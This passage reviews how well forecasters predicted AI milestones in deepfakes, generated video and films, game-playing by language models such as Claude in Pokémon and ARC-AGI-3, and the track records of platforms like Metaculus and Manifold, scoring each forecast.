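A deepfake uses AI to make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. In 2018 several researchers bet on whether a deepfake about a political candidate would reach two million views. Metaculus asked its users much the same question in *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, but limited it to people running for office that year. The 81 forecasters collectively gave it a 20% chance. It didn't happen, so their forecast has a Brier score of 0.04.

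*Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (Hwang, December 2018) reported that deepfakes "did not make an appearance" in that year's midterm elections, so the researchers who bet they wouldn't were right. Hwang also bet, correctly, that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in 2020. The best-known political deepfakes of 2020 were openly fake. In one, a House candidate in Florida showed an invented version of his opponent praising Barack Obama, to warn voters about the technology.

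Hwang added that deepfakes might never pose a significant threat. Nobody can score that forecast, because it has no date or probability, but the evidence since then is mixed. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted for generative AI in the 2024 elections did not happen. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, reading out his old tweets in what sounded like his own voice (Capital News Service, *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI*, 2026). The video shows that convincing deepfakes are now used in campaigns, but not that they change votes.

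Forecasts of how good deepfakes would look were less cautious. Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had thought deepfakes could become indistinguishable from reality in two to three years. In October 2019 he told WBUR (2019) that it could happen in as soon as six to 12 months, or between April and October 2020. Most deepfakes were still not very convincing at the end of 2020, but Li was talking about the best ones, and "as soon as" gives the early end of a range, so there is no fair way to measure how far off his timing was.

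Forecasters did well again on Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), which asked whether such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source. Their final forecast was 75%, and the answer was yes. The community's baseline score over the whole year was +30.8, about what a constant forecast of 62% would have scored, so forecasters were less confident for much of the year than at the end.

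### Two minutes of realistic video

Metaculus' 2019 question *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* comes closer to measuring what the technology could do. It required a resolution of at least 256 by 256 pixels, which is low even by the standards of old television. When forecasting ended in December 2021, the median prediction was January 2023. The community put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 75%.

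Both dates were too early. Runway, which sells a video generator, wrote in *The Turing Reel* (January 2026) that models from two years earlier produced "choppy, pixelated clips" a few seconds long. OpenAI unveiled a much better generator, Sora, in February 2024, but its clips lasted at most a minute. The median was therefore at least a year too early. The expected wait from the day forecasting closed was 13 months and the actual wait was at least 25, a ratio of about 0.5 or less. The 75% forecast for the end of 2023 has a Brier score of 0.56.

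How wrong the forecast was depends on what counts as one video. Metaculus had not resolved the question in August 2025, although by then anyone could join a dozen ten-second clips into a two-minute video. If the model has to produce two minutes of continuous, realistic footage, the milestone is much harder to reach, because small errors in a face or a room build up as the shot goes on.

### A generated film on a streaming service

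The crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix* (2023) had an easier job. The question covered six large streaming services and gave AI only eleven weeks, from mid-June to the end of August 2023. The final forecast of the 100 participants was 1%, and the answer was no.

The criteria covered most of the likely disputes in advance. The film or episode had to run at least 20 minutes. A film made by feeding ordinary footage into a generator would count, and so would a series of still images if text-to-video technology produced them. A film with only a few generated scenes would not count, nor would one that AI wrote but people shot in the usual way.

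The organizers soon had to apply these rules. The Marvel series *Secret Invasion* appeared on Disney+ that June with AI-generated opening credits, which some forecasters might have counted as a yes. On 30 June the organizers ruled that it did not count, citing the sentence about films with only some generated parts. Without that sentence, forecasters' results could have depended on guessing how the organizers would treat a title sequence rather than on judging the technology correctly.

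### Five seconds of a moving animal

The most disputed video question so far is about animals. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required an AI clip that people could not distinguish from five seconds of real footage of a single animal in action. Its creator, a user called Jacy, wrote detailed criteria:

- The animal had to do more than stand or walk. A snake slithering or a whale jumping would be enough.
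- If viewers saw the clip among 20 that someone presented as real footage, fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers should suspect it.
- There had to be more than one good example, but a company could pick its best results, even if each took ten tries.
- Most of the animal had to be visible, and the model could not simply reproduce real footage.

Jacy, who judged the market, promised not to trade in it. This was an advantage over Alexander's early grading of his own image bet. After OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, the price reached 93%, although Jacy had already said publicly that none of the Sora clips qualified. The best one showed a dalmatian only walking, and its body passed through window blinds. The traders who paid 93% were betting that the technology would improve within months or that Jacy would be more lenient than he had indicated.

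The market's probability fell to 66% by September and was 48% in December, according to a later copy of its Manifold page. The answer was no, so the Brier scores for the three probabilities are 0.86, 0.44 and 0.23. Even 48% was high, given that the market had only weeks left and the judge had not accepted any clips.

Jacy opened Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* with almost the same terms. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had released Sora 2 and Google had released Veo 3.1, and both were far better than anything from early 2024. Traders posted dozens of clips. Jacy gave reasons for rejecting six of them:

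| Clip | Jacy's objection |
|---|---|
| Dalmatian on an obstacle course | legs pass through solid objects |
| Wildlife documentary made with Veo 3.1 | almost all walking; the turtle and the fish swim for under five seconds |
| Snake in a grocery store | a second or two of movement, and perhaps too low a frame rate |
| Snake in a desert | the closest to qualifying, but too short, slow and simple |
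| Whale jumping | under five seconds, and the fins seem stiff |
| Snow leopard attacking a mountain goat | the leopard is good but too brief; the goat moves like a rag doll |

Most of these objections are at least partly about length. Jacy thought the leopard's movement was "actually pretty good" and saw nothing obviously fake in the grocery-store snake. The traders who expected a yes were nearly right about realism, but they underestimated the requirement for five seconds of continuous action, even though that figure was in the criteria from the start.

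Traders still contested the judging. One posted about 25 links to Sora 2 clips and asked whether anyone could give a reason for a no. Jacy had not watched them all and asked for fewer, better ones. Another trader complained that the rule against reproducing real footage was impossible to satisfy, since anything realistic must resemble real footage. Jacy answered that the output of mainstream tools such as Sora and Veo was probably original enough, so this rule did not decide the result. At least one trader agreed with the judge, replying "That's just not how a dog moves" to a clip that another user had called realistic.

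Jacy resolved the market as no on 30 January 2026. This shows only that nobody had brought the judge several clips that met every condition. One unpaid judge looked at only some of the clips that a few traders had found or made, so the generators may have been able to make clips that qualified.

### What happens when viewers do the judging

Eight days earlier, Runway had published the kind of viewer test that the Manifold market described but never ran. The company showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten generated by its Gen-4.5 model, and asked which were real. The model generated each fake from the first frame of a real video. Runway generated each clip once and did not replace bad results.

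Viewers correctly identified clips as real or fake 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For animals and architecture, they were right only 45% to 47% of the time. From this result alone, one might conclude that the animal market should have resolved as yes.

But the two tests differ in important ways. Runway's model started from a real photograph of the animal, while the market required video from text alone. Runway also chose clips of things people often want to generate, so its animal clips may include a lot of standing and walking. And the viewers knew that many of the clips were fake, which makes people suspicious of real ones too. They called 56% of the generated clips fake, but also 42% of the real ones. Real footage would fail the market's 10% limit under those conditions, so the useful figure is the gap of 14 percentage points between the two rates.

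Runway's headline claim that over 90% of people could not reliably tell the difference also overstates its data. The company counted someone as able to tell only if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right. Someone who classifies 60% of clips correctly on average would reach 15 only about one time in eight. In addition, 9.5% of participants passed, compared with about 2% expected from guessing, so some viewers could evidently detect a difference.

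*Seeing is no longer Believing* (2026), a small study at Maastricht University, which doesn't sell a video generator, reported a similar result. Its 109 participants were right 52.4% of the time and tended to assume that what they saw was real. Neither their age nor their confidence predicted how well they did. By 2026, then, most people did little better than guess when judging whether short clips of ordinary subjects were AI-generated. Jacy's market, however, was about harder movements and closer inspection.

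### How the crowds scored

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 2016, "Wait, is this video for real?" | 63% | no | 0.40 | −0.99 |
| Metaculus 2016, "Wow this AI is very realistic" | 41% | no | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| Metaculus 2016, "it's beAIutiful!" | 48% | no | 0.23 | −0.65 |
| Metaculus 2018, candidate deepfake with two million views | 20% | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
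| Metaculus 2023, damaging deepfake on a front page | 75% | yes | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| RAND 2023, generated film on a streaming service | 1% | no | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Manifold 2024, animal clip (September price) | 66% | no | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| **Average** | **45%** | | **0.19** | **−0.54** |

The average score is better than the 0.25 that forecasters would get by always saying 50%, but they expected about three of the seven to come true and only one did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of one or none coming true would be about 7%.

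The crowds did much better on questions about what people would do with generated video than on the others, which, judging by their titles, depended on how something looked. The three questions of the first kind, which covered social media, the news and streaming services, have an average Brier score of 0.03, while the other four average 0.31. Forecasting whether a clip will look real may be harder than forecasting a front page because it requires knowing both the technology and the judge, rather than just something about newspapers. With so few questions, the difference could be luck, and the streaming question was almost settled when its final forecast was recorded.

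### Forecasts that expected too little

Most of the wrong forecasts above were too early, partly because of how people choose questions. People are more likely to open a market on animal clips when such clips seem about a year away. Nobody opens one on a milestone that seems impossible, so if AI reaches it, no forecast gets counted as too late.

Changes in a prediction market's price can still show that forecasters had expected less. In early 2023 Alexander asked on Manifold whether a text-to-video AI would be able to make a pretty good full-length film by 2028. The price rose from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI unveiled Sora a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). If traders had fully expected a generator that good by February 2024, its arrival would not have moved the price. The surprise may have been smaller than the ten-point rise suggests, because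 the price had dropped for no clear reason over the preceding months.

The forecast for Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) may also have been too late. Its 20 forecasters gave a median of July 2025, seven months after OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT users in December 2024. But the question was still open in mid-2025, which suggests that a release to subscribers did not meet its terms. Researchers in the 2016 survey were about five years too late in predicting when AI could make a video from a new camera angle, if the disputed verdict on that task is right.

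### A whole film from one prompt

Alexander's question about a full-length film is still open. In February 2024 he thought making one needed only "incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough". What he called the dumbest possible way to do it was to have GPT-4 write a plot summary, expand it into an outline of 100 points, and ask Sora for one minute of video for each point. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected AI to be able to make feature films by 2030.

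Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* sets a lower standard than the main market. The film need only be as good as famously bad ones such as *The Room*. It must have a minimally coherent plot and characters who usually advance it, and it must not be "too painful for humans to watch" to the end. In September 2024 the price was 68%. One trader had noticed earlier that it was trading at almost twice the main market's price, which puts the main market at about a third.

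Any AI that can make a good film can presumably also make a bad one. The ratio of the two prices therefore implied that if AI could make a film as good as *The Room* by 2028, there was about an even chance that it could also make a good one. One trader thought the gap between the prices was too wide, because the script is not the hard part of a blockbuster. On this view, an AI that could keep two hours of video coherent would already have solved most of the problem.

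Prices in markets that resolve so far in the future deserve less trust than usual. Another trader called this one badly mispriced and blamed Manifold's decision to stop lending traders play money against their positions. Without loans, anyone who corrects a wrong price has to leave their play money in the market for years, and experienced traders prefer to use it elsewhere.

Some traders thought in 2024 that AI could already make a film. One listed eight steps, each using a different program: write the script with a language model, break it into shots, make an image for each shot, animate the images, and add sound effects, voices, lip movements and music. The trader expected this to take a couple of weeks and several hundred dollars. Someone else replied that it would not count because the rules required one system to produce the whole film.

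### The attempt of July 2026

In July 2026 a hobbyist with a small YouTube channel tried a more automated version of the same plan. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard for an adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*, ran the video generators and supervised the editing. The result lasts 1 hour and 48 minutes, and its maker considers it a failure by the standards of cinema.

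Clip length is one reason. Google's Gemini Omni Flash, then at the top of a public ranking of text-to-video models, made clips of 4 to 12 seconds and could not extend them. Google's Veo 3.1 supplied the longer sequences by chaining clips together. The finished film has 849 clips averaging under eight seconds, whereas in 2024 Alexander had imagined 100 one-minute blocks.

Consistency is a bigger problem. Scenes usually look physically plausible, but they have little continuity from one cut to the next. Characters admire a waterfall while facing away from it, and one eats a piece of glass that has turned into a cookie. Veo gave lines to the wrong speaker, got left and right wrong, and showed the novel's half-human "swine-things" as ordinary pigs.

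A film also needs much greater reliability than a short clip. The animal market would have accepted a generator that succeeded once in ten tries. But if each of 849 finished clips has a 1% chance of a noticeable mistake, the film will contain eight or nine of them, and the chance of none is

0.99⁸⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. Viewers forgive some mistakes, so a watchable film doesn't need to be perfect. Still, success with five-second clips says little about how soon a generator will manage two hours.

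The project generated 6,358 clips and used 13% of them. A second attempt at a shot was much more likely to fail if the first had failed, probably because some shots required things the generator could not do. Retrying therefore helped less than it would have if every attempt had the same chance of success.

The language models had trouble too. Claude's first storyboard ran 49 minutes, although the instructions asked for a feature film of a book that takes five hours to read aloud. After each cut, the maker wrote about 400 lines of corrections, and the models fixed the main types of error but lost track of the rest. That much human help would disqualify the film under Manifold's terms even if it were good. The film also required twelve models from five companies. Another hobbyist got better results with 20-minute anime episodes by making more of the decisions personally.

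At Omni Flash's price of $0.10 a second, the finished film would cost $645 in video alone, and all the footage, including rejected clips, would cost $5,146. The trader's estimate of several hundred dollars was about right for a film in which every clip works the first time, but about ten times too low for a real attempt. Prices had fallen only modestly since the first public version of Sora. Manifold's *How much will it cost to generate 10 minutes of video* (2024) resolved to $125, the highest of four options, which covered anything above $75. Ten minutes from Omni Flash cost $60.

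The maker expects all these problems to be gone by the end of 2027, in time for the 2028 markets. That forecast depends on the main developers continuing to prioritize video, and one of them has stopped. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was discontinuing Sora, whose debut had moved the film market two years earlier.

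### The most popular film on a streaming service

The Metaculus question *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) concerns rankings on a popular streaming service. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from January 2027 to July 2038, and 5.4% of the probability lay beyond 2199. If the cumulative probability rises evenly from January 2027 to June 2029, forecasters gave about a 35% chance by the start of 2028.

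That is close to the 2024 prices in Manifold's main film market, even though the questions differ a great deal. A good generated film might never come near first place because audiences dislike the idea or no studio pays to promote it, and a mediocre one could reach first place for a day because viewers are curious. The Manifold question also requires a film made from a single prompt, while a studio seeking an audience would have people rework every scene. Forecasters may have considered these differences and reached a similar number by coincidence, or they may have based their forecasts on a general impression of how far away AI films are.

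The forecast gives a 25% chance that a generated film will rank first before 21 January 2027. If none has by then, that won't prove the forecast wrong, but forecasters will have good reason to move the median later.

### Musk's forecasts for 2026

Elon Musk gave a much earlier date. In October 2025 he posted that Grok, the AI model from his company xAI, would make a movie that was "at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027" (Video Games Chronicle, *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’*, 2025). A few months earlier, xAI had introduced a tool that made six-second video clips.

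Musk made a more ambitious forecast in July 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026), he wrote that xAI's video generator would make a full-length film of the *Odyssey* before the end of the year, and that it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer".

Both deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. Musk stated no probabilities, so the forecasts cannot be given a Brier score. They are also partly announcements of plans, since he controls the company and can assign as many people to a film as he likes. He does not specify in either post how much those people may do, and a film that editors assemble from thousands of generated clips would be a much smaller achievement than one generated from a single prompt. For "watchable", a judge could use the test from Manifold's low-quality market and ask whether ordinary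 viewers can bear to sit through the whole film, but there is no comparable test for being true to the art of Homer.

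## Forecasts about language models and agents playing games, 2021 to 2026

Developers built and trained AlphaGo, Libratus and AlphaStar to play one game each. As language models improved, forecasters began to ask whether a general model could play a game it had not been built for. The 2016 survey had included a similar task, which was to play a random new computer game about as well as a novice.

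Forecasts about language models playing games are harder to score. A language model needs other software to send it pictures of the game and press the buttons. This software, called a harness or scaffold, can also do part of the playing, for example by working out a route through a maze. A forecast that allows any harness can therefore come true long before one that allows only a simple harness.

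### Diplomacy

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then move their armies at the same time.

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy well against people. Kokotajlo's essay had predicted this two to three years too late, and the expected wait was about three times the actual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay's accuracy but lists Diplomacy among its misses. The forecast has no Brier score because Kokotajlo gave no probability. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had not been confident of every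 detail.

Kokotajlo also thinks Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched human players only when they did not know they were facing an AI. He recalls that its developers feared people who knew could talk it into giving up its resources. If the milestone requires opponents who know they are playing an AI, Cicero did not reach it in 2022, and the forecast may not have been too late.

He correctly expected useful AI agents in 2025, but he thought developers would create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers instead used mathematics, coding and web-research problems. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side, since processing video games is expensive and an assistant that plays them would bring in little extra revenue.

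### When would Claude finish Pokémon?

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were making progress in Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges, and then has to beat five strong trainers in a row. The game mostly waits for the player's input, so a slow model can still win. David Hershey of Anthropic ran a public stream of Claude's attempts.

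Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March. An early median forecast was 13 July 2025, with the middle half of the forecast between 12 June and 4 September and a 4.9% probability that Claude would finish after the end of the year. Claude finished in May 2026. The median was about ten months too early, and the wait it implied from the question's opening was 0.3 times the actual wait. The implied 95% probability that Claude would finish by the end of 2025 has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0.

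Only five people had forecast by then, and they may not have formed their opinions independently. One forecaster, in the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, partly blamed themselves for the error because they had regularly shared their impressions of Claude's progress with the others. The same person reported that Metaculus forecasters did much better on a 2026 version of the question, where from February onward they expected May or June.

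The first forecast was so far off partly because Claude's progress was very uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co., and then over 50,000 more to get through it. It kept treating objects on the floor as worthless, including the key it needed. A later building took it 112,000 steps. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months because it could not reliably find the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Anyone who extrapolated from how much of the game Claude had completed would have expected a win long before it came.

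Opus 4.7 could recognize the switches, and it finished the game. Hershey had also changed the harness to let the model zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. But he had removed some help, including a second copy of Claude that criticized the first one's decisions. Nobody appears to have run the older models with the new harness, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it.

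### The same game with more or less help

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the game, in May 2025. Google's chief executive celebrated the win, but BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reports that an engineer unaffiliated with Google had created the stream. His harness gave Gemini much more help than Claude received. He reduced the help in later runs after criticism.

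The table shows how the July 2025 forecast would have scored if the question had been about a language model finishing any of these Pokémon games with a given amount of help.

| Run | Finished | Help from the harness | Timing error of a July 2025 forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | May 2025 | a map, data on where the character could walk, and helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | +0.2 |
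| Gemini, Blue, later run | about March 2026 | none of those, but it could write its own route-finding programs | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | May 2026 | marks on the tiles where the character could walk, zoom, saved screenshots and notes | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | June 2026 | no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory | −0.9 |

So the same date would have been two months too late if any harness counted, and eleven months too early if the model had to rely on screenshots. This doesn't excuse the Metaculus forecasters, because their question was specifically about the Claude stream.

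A related market, Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, resolved yes on 12 June 2025, after OpenAI's model o3 finished the game. Two earlier prices, 44% and 41%, have Brier scores of 0.31 and 0.35. Traders had disagreed about how much scaffolding to allow. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argues that Claude's stream was the best test of the underlying models because rival projects gave theirs significantly more help. But a stricter rule might not have changed the answer, because with a harness comparable to Claude's, Gemini also finished Pokémon Blue about two months before Claude finished Red.

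### As well as a ten-year-old

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI could match or beat an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of similar difficulty. Her forecast excluded models trained specially for the game and harnesses that gave more help than Claude's Pokémon harness.

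In August 2026, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that the forecast had already come true. She cited Opus 4.7's win and the June run in which Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in about 50 hours. If she is right, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.04.

The comparison with a child is debatable. The blogger qingze writes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that a human playthrough takes about 25 hours, half of Fable 5's time, although a ten-year-old may be slower than the average player. Cotra thought it fairest to compare how much computation a brain and a model each use, and she roughly estimated that Fable 5 learned the game more efficiently than a child would. Her original wording did not mention computation, although comparing it is a reasonable way to study learning.

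Cotra also gave about a 20% chance that AI would match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategic card game that was not yet out, so the model could not have trained on guides to it. By August, agents with a harness built for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Her forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04 if no AI reaches the standard by 31 December and 0.64 if one does. In her August post, Cotra described the target as a top player with 50 hours of practice. She did not specify the hours in the January version, so a judge should say which version they are using.

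### What Fable 5 knew before it started

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a time-lapse of the June run. Anthropic did not publish the harness, so qingze built one with two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for writing notes. qingze also examined nine other well-known Pokémon harnesses and found that only one gave the model just screenshots. Some that supposedly relied on vision also gave the model its exact position from the game's memory.

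In qingze's test, Fable 5 won the first of the eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This showed that it could make steady progress from screenshots. The blogger concluded that finishing the game now depended only on budget, but the test alone can't support that, because Opus 4.6 got almost to the end and then stayed stuck for months.

The model's written reasoning also showed prior knowledge of the game. It included instructions for an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it, and it identified the Pokémon its rival would choose. The harness included an instruction not to rely on such knowledge. Pokémon is therefore a poor test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, even without help from the harness.

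### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids this problem by using 135 new games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. Human performance counts as 100%. That spring, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7, the model that finished Pokémon Red, scored 0.18%.

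The Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* counts only scores on the official, verified leaderboard. ARC Prize made its scoring rules more generous after the market opened, and in April the market's creator decided to use the new rules. The prices below are from after that decision.

| Reached 50% before | Price | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
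| July 2026 | 15% | no | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| January 2027 | 52% | yes | 0.23 | −0.65 |
| July 2027 | 81% | yes | 0.04 | −0.21 |

The best model on 24 July was Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* reports a score of 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, so a model first passed 50% in those twelve weeks. If the market's probability rose evenly between July and January, its median was late December 2026, two to five months too late. The expected wait from mid-April was 1.4 to 2.5 times the actual wait.

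The traders still did fairly well. A 52% chance of reaching 50% within the year was a bold forecast when the best published score was below 1%. But only 26 people traded, and the three cut-offs all concern the same event, so they aren't three independent successes.

By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, but its much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 2.82%. The best models can now work out small, unfamiliar games about as well as the people who set the benchmark's standard, though this is weak evidence of how well they would play long commercial games or games that require fast reactions.

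### Which ARC-AGI-3 score counts?

In April ARC Prize listed a score of 95.3% for a harness built with as much human knowledge of the games as possible. A month later OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that has memory and can run code, scored 5.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* gives both scores, which are for the public games and are not on the verified leaderboard. If the Manifold market had accepted any harness, it could have resolved as yes in April, and the traders' median date would have been eight months too late.

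Harnesses that contain no knowledge of the games can also affect scores. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard one, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with one that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, for less money and at a lower reasoning setting. Both scores pass a 50% threshold, but the answer to a forecasting question with a 90% threshold would have depended on which harness counted.

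OpenAI had already complained about this over an earlier model. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, responded that companies could use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepted "a potential parity issue" between companies as long as they disclosed settings and costs. The rule is sensible, because a customer would use those settings too. But it also lets a company raise its score without improving the model, so forecasters have to predict changes in the software as well.

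### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that xAI's next model, Grok 5, play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a fast game between two teams of five. According to GameRevolution, he said Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. These limits would rule out the advantages that made AlphaStar's first StarCraft wins disputed.

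The world champions, T1, accepted the challenge the same week, and a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it, but Sheep Esports reported that nobody had set a date. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5. In November 2026 Musk was still describing what Grok 5 would be able to do in the coming months.

Musk wrote "Let's see if Grok 5 can", which is a challenge rather than a forecast, so it has no probability to score. On Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, the price of a Grok win was 11.5% in mid-March, according to PolyPulse's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?*. The latest recorded price, from Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?*, is 3%. If Grok does not win by 31 December, these forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.001.

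Such good scores would reveal little about whether traders understood Grok's abilities, because the market also resolves as no if the match never takes place:

chance of yes = chance of a match × chance that Grok wins it

A market price of 11.5% could reflect a 23% chance of a match and a 50% chance that Grok would win it, or a certain match and an 11.5% chance that Grok would win. The market's criteria also leave out Musk's limits on vision and speed, so Grok could meet them by winning with a direct feed of game data, which would fail Musk's own test.

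Playing at human speed remains a separate milestone for general models, because Claude can think for as long as it likes between moves in Pokémon. In Manifold's *When will a Claude model think fast*, traders gave a 9% chance by January 2027, and 54% by June 2028, that a general-purpose Claude model would think as quickly as its Pokémon character moves. One trader thought Anthropic would have to build a real-time Claude deliberately and doubted that this was a priority.

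## Track records of forecasting platforms and panels on AI questions, 2019 to 2026

Most of the forecasts covered so far concern one milestone each, and a single miss may be bad luck. Several groups have scored forecasts on larger sets of AI questions. Few of these questions are about games, images or video, but the larger sets are a better test of whether forecasters tend to err in one direction.

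### Metaculus' own record

In 2023 Metaculus scored its forecasts on all the AI questions it had resolved by then, 64 with a yes/no answer and 88 with a number or date as the answer. Their subjects included laws, funding and company strategy as well as what AI could do. Metaculus compared two ways of pooling the same forecasts. The community prediction is a median, while the "Metaculus Prediction" gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then moves the result further from 50%.

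| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast that assumes no knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The last row is a baseline that gives every yes/no question 50% and, for questions about numbers and dates, spreads the probability evenly over the allowed range. The community improved on it by 17% for yes/no questions and 44% for the others. The even spread is easier to beat because a question's author can set a range much wider than anyone thinks plausible.

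The study replied to an earlier analysis that put the community's Brier score on AI questions at 0.237 and described it as close to random. Both studies' scores are correct, but the earlier, worse one covered a single category on the site and left out AI questions filed elsewhere. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in that same category, so how forecasts were pooled mattered more than which questions were included.

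Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives probability p expects a Brier score of

p(1 − p)

which equals 0.207 when p is 29% or 71%. If most AI questions are less certain than that, nobody can do much better. In simulations that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score still came out worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

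The community may have been well calibrated, but forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing much. In the narrower category, 36.5% of the yes/no questions resolved yes. Someone who gave every question that probability would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237, although nobody could have known the percentage in advance.

Early forecasts were also worse. In the same category, the community's average score was 0.198 when questions resolved and 0.254 a year earlier. Only 13 questions had been open that long, so the second figure is rough, but it is more relevant to milestones that are years away.

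### The AI progress tournament

In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. The resulting tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to over six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed.

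All 69 questions had numeric answers. The log score for such a question depends on how much probability the forecast put near the right answer, compared with an even spread over the allowed range. An even spread scores 0, and higher is better. The tournament's mean score was 0.701, while the mean for all of the site's questions of this type was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread.

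Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or that forecasters may have been less careful. Two extreme misses, both on graphics cards, whose prices rose steeply after the pandemic, scored −8.1 and −5.7. Leaving them out raises the mean only to about 0.93, so they don't explain the gap.

### How the outcomes reveal a bias

A log score measures the size of an error but not its direction. To find the direction, Prieto checked where each outcome fell within its forecast.

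Forecasters on one question predicted the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test in which programs find objects in photographs. They gave a 50% chance of a score below 57.4 and a 75% chance of one below 57.6. The best score was 58.7, at the 97th percentile of the forecast. One such result means little, but across many questions, the percentiles of calibrated forecasts should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. An average well above 50 means that forecasters underestimated the results, and many percentiles near both 0 and 100 mean that the forecasts were too narrow.

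Prieto found no significant bias across all 69 questions together, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The averages below are calculated from Prieto's data, with the benchmarks also separated by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Average percentile of the outcome |
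|---|---|---|
| Image benchmarks | 19 | 73 |
| Language benchmarks | 11 | 57 |
| The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 2 | 0 |
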